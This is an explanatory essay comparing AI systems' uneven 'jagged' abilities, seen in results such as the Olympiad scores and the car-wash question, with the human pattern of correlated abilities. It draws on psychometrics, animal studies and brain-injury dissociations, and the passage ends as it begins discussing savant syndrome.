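# Judging AI competence by the pattern of human abilities

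## What it means to judge AI by the pattern of human abilities

People judge one another's abilities from small samples. A teacher expects a pupil who is good at mathematics to cope with physics, and an employer who sees an applicant get a simple sum wrong will not trust them with the accounts. Such guesses are right often enough to be useful because human mental abilities follow a familiar pattern. Many people now make the same guesses about artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn to predict the next word by training on vast amounts of text.

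A capability profile is the pattern of a person's or a system's strengths and weaknesses across tasks. The human template is the assumption that an AI system's profile resembles a person's. Forecasts of what AI systems will do, and of the harm they could cause, often rely on this assumption, and they can go wrong where the system's profile differs from a person's.

### An Olympiad medal and a trip to the car wash

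*How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, April 2026) contrasts two results. AI built by Google and OpenAI correctly answered five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Chatbots told a software engineer in Sri Lanka to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, although he had explained that he needed to take his car there.

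The mathematical result is solid. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language and within the 4.5 hours that students get, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The contest's coordinators graded its proofs and awarded 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants receive. OpenAI's system also earned 35, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced full marks at the 2026 contest, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants reached, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

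Another version of the errand question spread more widely. In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kevin wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. He tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026), and all four recommended walking (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *The Model Says Walk*, 2026). Wunderlich repeated the question with 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single try, 42 of them chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models correctly chose driving every time and 33 never did.

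Suppose one person had won the medal and also given the advice to walk. The medal would lead anyone to expect sound arithmetic, some talent for related subjects and enough sense to run an errand. The advice, if the person meant it, would suggest someone who was not listening or could not follow a simple plan, and nobody would expect that person to do well at an Olympiad. This last inference is weak even for people, because a quick choice between two options is poor evidence of how someone reasons. When Opper had another company, Rapidata, put the same two options to 10,000 people, only 71.5% chose "drive".

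Neither guess is safe for a machine. Google DeepMind had given its Olympiad model additional training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. A teenager who prepares just as narrowly also has years of everyday experience, including running errands, which the model's extra training need not have supplied. Failing the errand question doesn't necessarily mean a system is weak, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both of which Wunderlich counted as top-tier models at the time, chose walking on all ten tries.

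The pairing does have a flaw, because the system that earned the medal score was not one of the chatbots that recommended walking. Product names obscure such differences. Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than people would expect, with a self-reported training cutoff of April 2024. Someone who reads about the medal and then chats with the voice mode may think a single system has a puzzling gap in its abilities, when the two are different models.

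### What a wrong answer shows, and what a right one shows

The car-wash question illustrates the distinction between performance, what a system does on a given test, and competence, what it can do under suitable conditions. If a model recommends walking, it may lack the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 requests that each contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could draw a model into calculating an answer. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided this trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models stayed below 30%. Some models went ahead even after noticing the problem, and GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases where it noticed. When the researchers asked about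 the underlying fact without the original framing, the models could often supply it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the competence is present and that the failure lies in eliciting the knowledge. That is probably right for many items, but two features of the study weaken the conclusion. The researchers asked the follow-up questions in cases where the model had already noticed the trap, so it is unsurprising that they found the knowledge. They also selected requests because a strong model had failed them, so the failure rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in daily use.

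A right answer is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" because it has registered where the car must be, or because it has learned that driving is the cautious reply to questions of this kind. To separate the two they wrote pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. A person going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, can perfectly well walk. Let $p_A$ be how often a model picks the demanding option (driving) when the hidden requirement applies, and $p_R$ how often it picks that option when the requirement is gone. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference:

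$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so it scores zero despite a perfect record on the original question. Across 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the demanding option every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it was not, for a selectivity of 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their agreement also determined which scenarios stayed in the test. Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, most by a modest margin, but the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, scored only 0.41.

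The same researchers also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Six of the seven favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car shifted the answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but never determined the answer on its own. Few people would reason like that, because anyone who sees the point of the question sees it at every distance. One answer is therefore much more informative about a person than about a model.

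### The origin of "jagged intelligence"

The usual label for this unevenness comes from *Jagged Intelligence* (July 2024) by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. He observed that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9, miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier" and made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe. Some things, he wrote, "work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically", and it is not always obvious in advance which is which. In people, by contrast, he wrote that many abilities are "highly correlated" and grow together from birth to adulthood.

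The adjective "jagged" is slightly older. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traced it for the American Dialect Society's mailing list and found that Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, had replied to Karpathy within minutes. Mollick pointed to a 2023 paper he wrote with Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and seven others. It described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about as difficult. Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across the paper.

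"By human standards" is the important phrase in Karpathy's post. Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, which researchers measure by the share of people who fail it or the time it takes them. About 99% of the contestants at the 2026 Olympiad, who were already their countries' best, fell short of full marks, and 28.5% of Rapidata's respondents got the car wash question wrong. On a chart with tasks ordered from easiest to hardest for people, a person's success rate would slope downwards fairly smoothly, while a language model's would have peaks and holes in odd places. Jaggedness is this unevenness in an AI system's abilities, measured against the human pattern. It depends on the standard chosen. Measured against a pocket calculator, people would look jagged, since they hold conversations without effort but fail at multiplying ten-digit numbers.

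Karpathy did not think the gaps were fundamental, and many of his examples have since disappeared, as Metz acknowledges. Later complaints are different. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Mollick wrote that the jaggedness of Anthropic's newest model "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He found that the model lacked taste and judgment. It produced promising economic research that ran to 182 pages, because it answered each critique with a new analysis and never cut anything. In the same month, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's latest model solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what the user wanted. Both are individual users' impressions, not measurements, but they suggest that jaggedness was not limited to the models of 2024.

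### Three assumptions inside the template

The human template bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The clustering assumption is that abilities come together, so that skill at one thing indicates skill at others. Someone who relies on it will expect a system with an Olympiad medal to write a sensible business letter. The assumption has some basis for AI. Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning also tended to resist their traps better, so a model's skill at one thing is some evidence of its skill at others.

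The difficulty assumption is that tasks have a single order of difficulty, the human one. If people find task A easier than task B, then whatever can do B can do A. The car wash is a simple counterexample. The difficulty assumption is different from the claim that abilities cluster. A chess program may solve easy chess problems more reliably than hard ones, just as people do, and be unable to read a sentence. Its difficulties follow the human order within chess, but its abilities do not cluster. Conversely, each new model in a series might improve on the last in every subject, so that abilities rise together, and still miss questions that a child would get right.

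The scale assumption treats ability as a single line on which animals, people and machines each have a place. On this view, anything beyond the human range is like a cleverer human. The assumption shapes how people imagine superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. But a system that outdid every living mathematician and still gave bad advice about errands would have no obvious place on the line.

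### How each assumption moves an estimate of risk

None of the three consistently leads people to overestimate or underestimate risk. With clustering, for example, an official who sees a chatbot handle a practical question badly may conclude that it could not help anyone break into a computer network, and so underestimate the risk. After watching it write excellent software, the same official may assume it is equally good at running a laboratory, and so overestimate the risk.

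The difficulty assumption lowered some people's estimates of AI's abilities after the car-wash question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. The assumption can also raise estimates, as when someone reads of the Olympiad result and supposes that the system can do every easier step in a harmful plan, such as ordering supplies or keeping to a schedule. This makes deliberate misuse look more likely to succeed. It also makes accidents look less likely, because a system that can do the hard things seems safe to trust with the easy ones.

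People who place intelligence on a single scale can reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* presents the alarming version, in which the range from the "village idiot" to the greatest genius is a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence, so AI might pass from below it to far above it before anyone reacts. Critics reply that nobody can rank every creature and machine by a single number. The essay dismisses this as a quibble, like refusing to discuss machines larger than a human because "largeness" is ill-defined. The reassuring version treats the machine as a brilliant person and asks what brilliant people can do on their own. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) notes that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, took 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while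 80% went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium, without which the physicists could not have built a bomb. This is a good point about physical bottlenecks, but it says less about harms that need no factory, and it judges what an AI system could do by what a group of scientists could do.

### Why the template is tempting

Someone who judges a stranger's overall ability by one or two displays of skill will do better than chance, because scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population. Psychologists call this finding the positive manifold. People judge each other this way without being taught to, and they can't easily stop.

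AI companies have also built products that encourage people to judge AI as they would a person. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes much of the tendency to see a chatbot as an individual mind to its fluent language and its use of "I". Before chatbots, only people could converse so well, and a person's fluency on a subject is fair evidence that they understand some of it.

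Testing reinforces the tendency to judge AI by the pattern of human abilities. Developers score their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks; one popular example consists of more than 8,000 word problems at primary-school level. Some of the tests, such as bar exams and IQ tests, were designed for people. Mitchell objects that these rest on unstated assumptions about the candidate, for instance that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A high mark on a bar exam predicts something about a law graduate because law graduates resemble one another in what the exam leaves out, but a language model does not resemble them in those respects.

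Mitchell traces part of the trouble to the field's name. In the 1950s, John McCarthy pushed for "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". Probably no one would give an IQ test to a complex information processor, or be much surprised if it excelled at geometry but could not help repair a car.

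## Why human abilities go together

More than a century of evidence supports the clustering assumption, at least for people. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the rankings of boys at a preparatory school in four school subjects, in music, and in pitch discrimination (the ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones). One of the subjects was English, which included every lesson taught in English, such as history and geography. Spearman expressed each comparison as a correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when one doesn't help predict the other.

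| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, a pattern called the positive manifold. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek tended to be good at mathematics too, and even at a listening test with no obvious connection to grammar.

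Spearman also noticed that the numbers shrink in a regular way towards the right and the bottom of the table. He inferred that every activity draws, to a different degree, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". If test $i$ depends on the common function to degree $\lambda_i$, and the tests share nothing else, the correlation between any two of them is

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

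The correlation of classics with each other measure should then exceed that of mathematics by the same ratio. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but 1.47 for pitch.

Spearman claimed too much for his data. The main correlation in this part of his study rested on 22 pupils. After he corrected for measurement error, the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination came out at 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another, although no true correlation can exceed 1. He averaged these figures with the results of a second method and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. Later researchers confirmed the positive correlations but not the idea that a single factor accounts for all of them. Spearman's own figures already contained an exception to that idea, because Latin grammar and Latin translation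 had something in common that the French exercises did not share.

### How large the general factor is

Psychologists summarise the positive manifold by giving each person a single score, on the g factor. A common way to extract this factor is principal component analysis. The analyst gives each test a weight, adds up each person's weighted scores, and chooses the weights that make these sums differ as much as possible between people. The squared weights must sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the differences. The resulting sum is the first component. Analysts judge its importance by its share of the total variance, a measure of how much scores differ.

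The arithmetic is easy when $K$ tests all correlate at the same level $r$. Each test then gets the same weight, $1/\sqrt{K}$. If every test has a variance of 1, the weighted sum has a variance of $1+(K-1)r$, while the total across the tests is $K$. The first factor's share is therefore

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

When three tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 67% of the variance in scores. When ten tests correlate at 0.3, it explains 37%. Part of that gap comes from the number of tests, since three tests at 0.3 would give 53%. Even three unrelated tests would give 33%, so the percentage means little unless one knows how many tests were used.

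In human test batteries, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. For a battery of ten equally correlated tests, that implies correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one of these tests is in roughly the top sixth, and the best guess for their score on another is between the 63rd and 71st percentile. Such predictions are useful to an employer with many applicants, but they can be far off for any one applicant.

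The general factor does not depend much on which tests a psychologist picks. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities on their own, according to Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) in *The evolution of general intelligence*.

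About half of the variance remains, and much of it is also structured. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three layers. The top layer is the general factor. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems without relying on what one has learned) and crystallised knowledge (using what one has learned). The bottom layer contains narrow abilities. Psychologists merged this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which is now widely accepted. Some researchers think fluid reasoning and the general factor are the same thing.

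### Four explanations of the correlations

This arithmetic doesn't show why the correlations exist, because any set of tests that all correlate positively will produce a first component with positive weights on every test, whatever the cause. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical component, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes people do well or badly. Psychologists agree far more about psychometric g than about psychological g.

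Spearman and the American psychologist Arthur Jensen believed that human abilities go together because they share a common cause. Spearman later described it as mental energy, and Jensen as processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. On this view, a person with more of it does better at everything. The correlation between g and brain size fits this account, but a common cause need not be an ability. In a commentary published with the article by Burkart and colleagues, Arslan and colleagues point to harmful mutations as a possible cause. People carry different numbers of them, and a mutation that disturbs early development could impair many abilities at once. This would also help explain why test scores correlate with health and height.

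A common cause makes abilities correlate only if it varies between individuals. Everyone needs oxygen to take a test, but oxygen does not create a general factor among people who all have enough of it. AI models would show the human pattern if some quantity that varied from model to model, perhaps the amount of computation used to train them, raised every ability. That is possible, but a theory that explains the human pattern by nerves or mutations gives no reason to expect it.

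In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations need no common cause. Suppose the mind contains a great many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a random sample of them. Any two tests will then have some processes in common. If one test uses a share $p_1$ of all the processes and another uses $p_2$, and every process matters equally, the expected correlation is

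$$r = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

Ten tests that each use 30% of the processes will correlate at about 0.3, and a first factor will take 37% of the variance, even though this mind has no general ability. The formula has the same form as Spearman's, with $\sqrt{p}$ in place of $\lambda$, so the regularity that impressed Spearman fits Thomson's theory equally well. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* concludes that the correlations would disappear if researchers could build tests that measured only one attribute each. Nobody seems able to build such tests, which makes the theory hard to refute.

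In Thomson's theory, whether abilities go together depends on how a mind does its tasks. People probably use much of the same mental machinery for algebra and for planning a journey. A chess program and a translation program share no such machinery, so how well one plays chess is no evidence of how well the other translates. A single large neural network might use the same parts for many tasks or different parts for different tasks, and the only way to find out is to examine the network or its results.

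Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They assumed that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons well works out the meaning of more new words. A stripped-down case with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Let each ability settle at a level that equals its own independent starting resources plus a fraction $m$ of the other ability's level. If the two resources vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is

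$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

A modest $m$ of 0.2 already gives 0.38.

Mutualism has some direct support. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabulary improved more at reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a general factor or one in which reasoning improves knowledge but not the reverse. But the study covers only two abilities and begins at an age when most of the growth has already happened. It is good evidence that abilities can support each other, but weaker evidence that this explains the whole positive manifold.

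This theory is the easiest of the four to apply to AI because it is about learning, not biology. If practice at programming makes a model better at logic, its abilities may improve together. But the theory predicts that abilities will not cluster when developers train each skill separately and one skill does not help another.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed the fourth explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. It keeps Thomson's idea of overlapping samples but drops the assumption that tests draw on all processes equally. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, tests draw on general processes more often than on specialised ones. The general processes are executive functions, such as holding information in mind, directing attention and suppressing a first impulse. Nearly every test requires them, so someone with a poor working memory will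 lose marks on both verbal and spatial problems. Burkart and colleagues put the average correlation between working memory and g at 0.72, which is consistent with this theory but also with the view that working memory is itself the common cause.

An AI system would reproduce the human pattern of abilities only if its tasks competed for a similarly limited resource. A pocket calculator can easily store a ten-digit number, and a computer program can store a whole book. Such systems may well have bottlenecks, but probably not the same ones as people, and the abilities that share a bottleneck may not be the ones that go together in people.

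### General factors in other animals

Other animals offer a partial test of how far the pattern extends beyond people, since they have brains but no schooling or language. The best evidence comes from mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave them five learning tasks, including finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to fear a signal. Across several of their experiments, the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. In a sample of 43 mice, the factor did not simply reflect fear, general activity or sharper senses.

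Burkart and colleagues remark that such percentages resemble the human figure of about 40%. The resemblance is partly due to the number of tests. With five tasks, a first factor that explains 38–43% of the variance requires an average correlation of only about 0.23–0.29, whereas a battery of ten human tests needs 0.33 to reach 40%. One of the experiments at the top of the range used only 21 mice, and chance correlations inflate the first factor in a sample that small. Another team tested 60 mice on six tasks and found no general factor.

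Whether researchers find a general factor in chimpanzees depends partly on how they analyze the data. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single general factor in either group. Since they did not find one even in the children, their result is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack it. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees 13 of the same 16 tasks and reported a general factor. Part of the disagreement comes from rotation, an optional step that spreads the variance over several factors to make each easier to interpret. Rotating the factors in the Hopkins data made the general factor seem to disappear.

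Researchers have found something like a general factor in most of the bird species they have tested, though not in song sparrows. But *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tasks were below 0.25 in three earlier animal studies. It adds that such studies typically use fewer than 20 animals. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that low correlations could result from imprecise measurement, so the true relationships might be stronger than they look.

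On balance, positive correlations between abilities seem to occur in other animals too, and neither language nor school is necessary for them. But this is far from showing that every mind must have them. Mice, chimpanzees and pigeons inherited nerve cells, genes and a period of growth from common ancestors, and any of these could cause the correlations. Arslan and colleagues complain that the animal research lacks clear negative results, meaning a species in which a large, well-designed study looked for a general factor and found none. Without one, we cannot use the animal data to tell whether the cause is specific to intelligence or a general one such as mutations. Arslan and colleagues suggest including octopuses, which would be a better test because they solve problems with a nervous system that evolved largely apart from ours.

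### Differences between people and abilities within one person

The largest error in reasoning from the g factor to a single mind is to treat a fact about a population as a fact about an individual. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". This goes too far if it means that no common cause exists, since the correlations between abilities are compatible with one, but they are right that the correlations alone do not establish one. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make the same point in the title of their commentary, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

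Cars show that qualities can correlate across a population without a shared mechanism inside each member. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and stereos, so across many cars these qualities would correlate positively (a positive manifold), and the first factor would roughly track price. But no single component is responsible for all three, and a broken stereo doesn't mean the brakes will fail. In a fleet of identical cars the general factor would disappear, though each car would work just as well.

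*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that the g factor is likewise a feature of the sample and does not measure how general any one agent is. Someone with a high g score does better than most people across many tests, but the score does not show how evenly that person's abilities are spread. It also has no settled meaning for a test-taker from outside the population, such as a language model taking a human intelligence test. Krakauer and others have instead looked for a general factor among AI models, which at least compares models with other models.

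In 1904, Spearman noted that the best musician in the school he studied was far from the top intellectually. He did not regard the boy as a counterexample to the correlation between abilities, because a correlation is a tendency and allows for exceptions. A correlation across a school also cannot establish whether the same boy could have lost his arithmetic and kept his music. The evidence on that comes from individuals, including patients who lost one ability to a brain injury and kept others.

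## When human abilities come apart in brain injury and savant syndrome

Brain injuries seldom lower every ability by the same amount. A patient may lose the ability to do one task but keep the ability to do another, a pattern that neuropsychologists call a single dissociation. This pattern is not enough to show that the two tasks depend on different parts of the mind, because the patient may simply have lost the harder one. Someone with a sprained ankle can walk but not run, though both use the same legs.

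Suppose tasks A and B draw on the same mental resource. A needs 80 units of it, B needs 30, and a healthy person has 100. A patient left with 50 after an injury will fail A and pass B, even though the injury damaged nothing specific to A. Results can mislead in a similar way when one task is a less sensitive measure than another, a problem that *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns about in experiments that disrupt the brain with magnetic pulses.

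### Why a second patient matters

A second patient who passes A but fails B rules out the explanation that A is merely harder. If both tasks drew on the same resource, this patient would need at least 80 units left to pass A but fewer than 30 to fail B, which is impossible. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation in 1955, and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice examined the reasoning at length in a 1988 book.

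*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a general proof. Let $p$ be the amount of the resource a patient has, $f(p)$ their score on task A and $g(p)$ their score on task B, and assume that more of the resource never lowers either score. If patient 1 scores lower than patient 2 on A but higher on B, then

$$f(p_1) < f(p_2) \Rightarrow p_1 < p_2$$

$$g(p_1) > g(p_2) \Rightarrow p_1 > p_2$$

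No single resource can explain the scores, however hard either task is, because patient 1 would need to have both less and more of it than patient 2.

The proof works only if each patient beats the other on one of the tasks. Suppose patient 1 scores 90% on A and 80% on B, while patient 2 scores 30% on A and 50% on B. Patient 1 does better on A than on B, and patient 2 does the reverse, but patient 1 scores higher on both tasks and may just have more of a resource that both require. Healthy people also score unevenly, so researchers need to know how large a gap is normal. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* describes a common method, which compares the gap between a patient's two scores with the gaps in a healthy control group.

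A double dissociation also contradicts the strictest form of the difficulty assumption, since each patient can do a task that the other fails. The patients described below show that this form of the assumption fails even among humans.

### H.M. learned a skill he could not remember learning

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime, had surgery on both temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy. His seizures eased, but afterwards he could hold new information for only a few minutes and not form long-term memories, according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*.

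The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand only in a mirror. The task is awkward at first because the mirror reverses some of the hand's movements. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* recounts that H.M. got better at it over three days, although each day he did not remember seeing the task before and did not even find it familiar.

H.M.'s case is a single dissociation, so it may only show that learning to trace needs less memory than remembering a session does. In 1984 Maryanne Martone and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people with Huntington's disease, which damages structures deep in the brain that help control movement. When given mirror-reversed words to read, these patients learned the skill slowly but recognised the words well afterwards, while people with amnesia learned the skill normally but were poor at recognising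 the words.

Psychologists often conclude from H.M. that skill and knowledge are separate, but *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that the case does not support this. The experimenters gave H.M. verbal instructions each time he did the task, and he could use them while he was tracing. It is also unclear how he improved, since *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that the brain's automatic correction of movements works against people in mirror-reversal tasks, even after a few days of training. These are good reasons to doubt that H.M. drew without using any knowledge, but they do not affect the narrower finding that he could improve at a task without remembering that he had practised it.

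### D.F. could use a shape she could not see

In 1988 a 34-year-old woman known as D.F. nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Afterwards she could still see colours and textures but could no longer recognise objects by their shape, a condition called visual form agnosia. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she could not tell a square block of wood from a rectangular one with the same surface area.

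D.F. did better when she acted on objects than when she reported what she saw. Researchers showed her a slot in a disc, set at a random angle, and her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the truth. When they asked her to put a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it moved, according to David Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*. She also opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks as she reached for them, but when she tried to show the blocks' width the same way without reaching, her answers were unrelated to their actual width.

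A patient called R.V. had the opposite problem. She had optic ataxia, a difficulty guiding movements by sight that follows damage to the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. Researchers gave both patients smooth, irregular, pebble-like shapes. R.V. could easily tell the shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places, so the objects often slipped. D.F. could not tell them apart but placed her fingers on stable points. Milner and Melvyn Goodale had proposed in 1992 that one brain pathway, the ventral stream, serves visual perception and another, the dorsal stream, serves the visual control of action. The two patients fit this proposal well.

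Later tests made D.F. look less like a pure case. Her brain scans show damage in the dorsal stream too. A reanalysis that compared her with 20 new control participants found her slightly but significantly worse at posting the card, and Whitwell and colleagues found a modest deficit in matching her grip to the width of the blocks. Neuropsychologists therefore describe her pattern as a strong dissociation, in which both abilities are impaired but one far more than the other, rather than a classic one, in which one ability stays normal. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, also report that she reaches poorly for things at the edge of her vision, and argue that she is not the mirror image of patients with optic ataxia.

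Her skill also had narrow limits. When researchers asked her to post a T-shaped object into a T-shaped hole, she succeeded on about half the trials and was usually off by about 90 degrees on the rest, as if she could use only one edge at a time. If they showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to act out picking it up, her grip no longer reflected its width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the block's width after 30 seconds. Milner concludes that complex or delayed actions also need the perceptual pathway, so the two pathways normally work together.

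Thomas Schenk proposed instead that D.F. normally relies on touch to make up for poor vision. In his experiment, a mirror made her see a block where there was none, and when her fingers closed on empty air, her grip stopped matching the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for an absent object is a form of pretending, which D.F. could not do because she had never perceived the block's shape. They note that healthy people's grip also changes in this situation and comes to resemble a deliberate estimate of width.

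This dispute is about how to describe the two abilities, and it doesn't affect the proof. The proof requires only that D.F. was better than R.V. at grasping the shapes and that R.V. was better than D.F. at telling them apart, even if neither patient was normal at either task.

### Arithmetic without grammar

People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, provide a way to test the common assumption that language and abstract thought are nearly the same thing. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, using arithmetic problems designed to resemble the grammar the men had lost. A reader must use word order to work out who killed whom in "The man killed the lion", just as they must use the order of the numbers to work out 13 − 59.

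| | Patient S.A. | Patient S.O. | Patient P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences such as "The lion killed the man" (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in both orders, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders, such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Times tables for 13, 15 and 18 (out of 36) | 36 | 32 | 33 |
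| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

None of the three men did better than chance at matching each sentence to one of two pictures. Their arithmetic was good, though not perfect. Someone who ignored the brackets and worked from left to right would get 24 instead of 6 for 36 ÷ (3 × 2), but the men made only four, one and two mistakes of this type. Mathematical training does not explain the results, because S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skills, was the weakest of the three at multiplication and division.

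All three men still understood many single words, and S.O. correctly judged whether 35 of 40 written sentences were grammatical. But S.A. and S.O. could still calculate exactly despite having trouble with number words, so they were probably not doing arithmetic by talking to themselves. Varley and colleagues suggest that language and mathematics may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or may share one that the men could no longer use for language. They also point out that language might help a child learn mathematics, even if an adult can manage without it.

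Other patients show the reverse pattern. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described an Italian woman, C.G., who after a stroke could not deal with numbers above four but still spoke and understood well. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews evidence that some people with severe aphasia can still solve logical problems, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. In one test of this last ability, researchers showed a patient without grammar a familiar container with an unexpected item inside, and the patient understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with this, since the areas that respond strongly to language respond little when people do arithmetic or solve puzzles.

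### Savants and how common they are

The patients above lost abilities they once had, but savant syndrome, an exceptional skill in a person with impaired general functioning, often begins in childhood. J. Langdon Down, the physician who named it in 1887, described a patient who could recite Gibbon's *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* word for word, according to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*.

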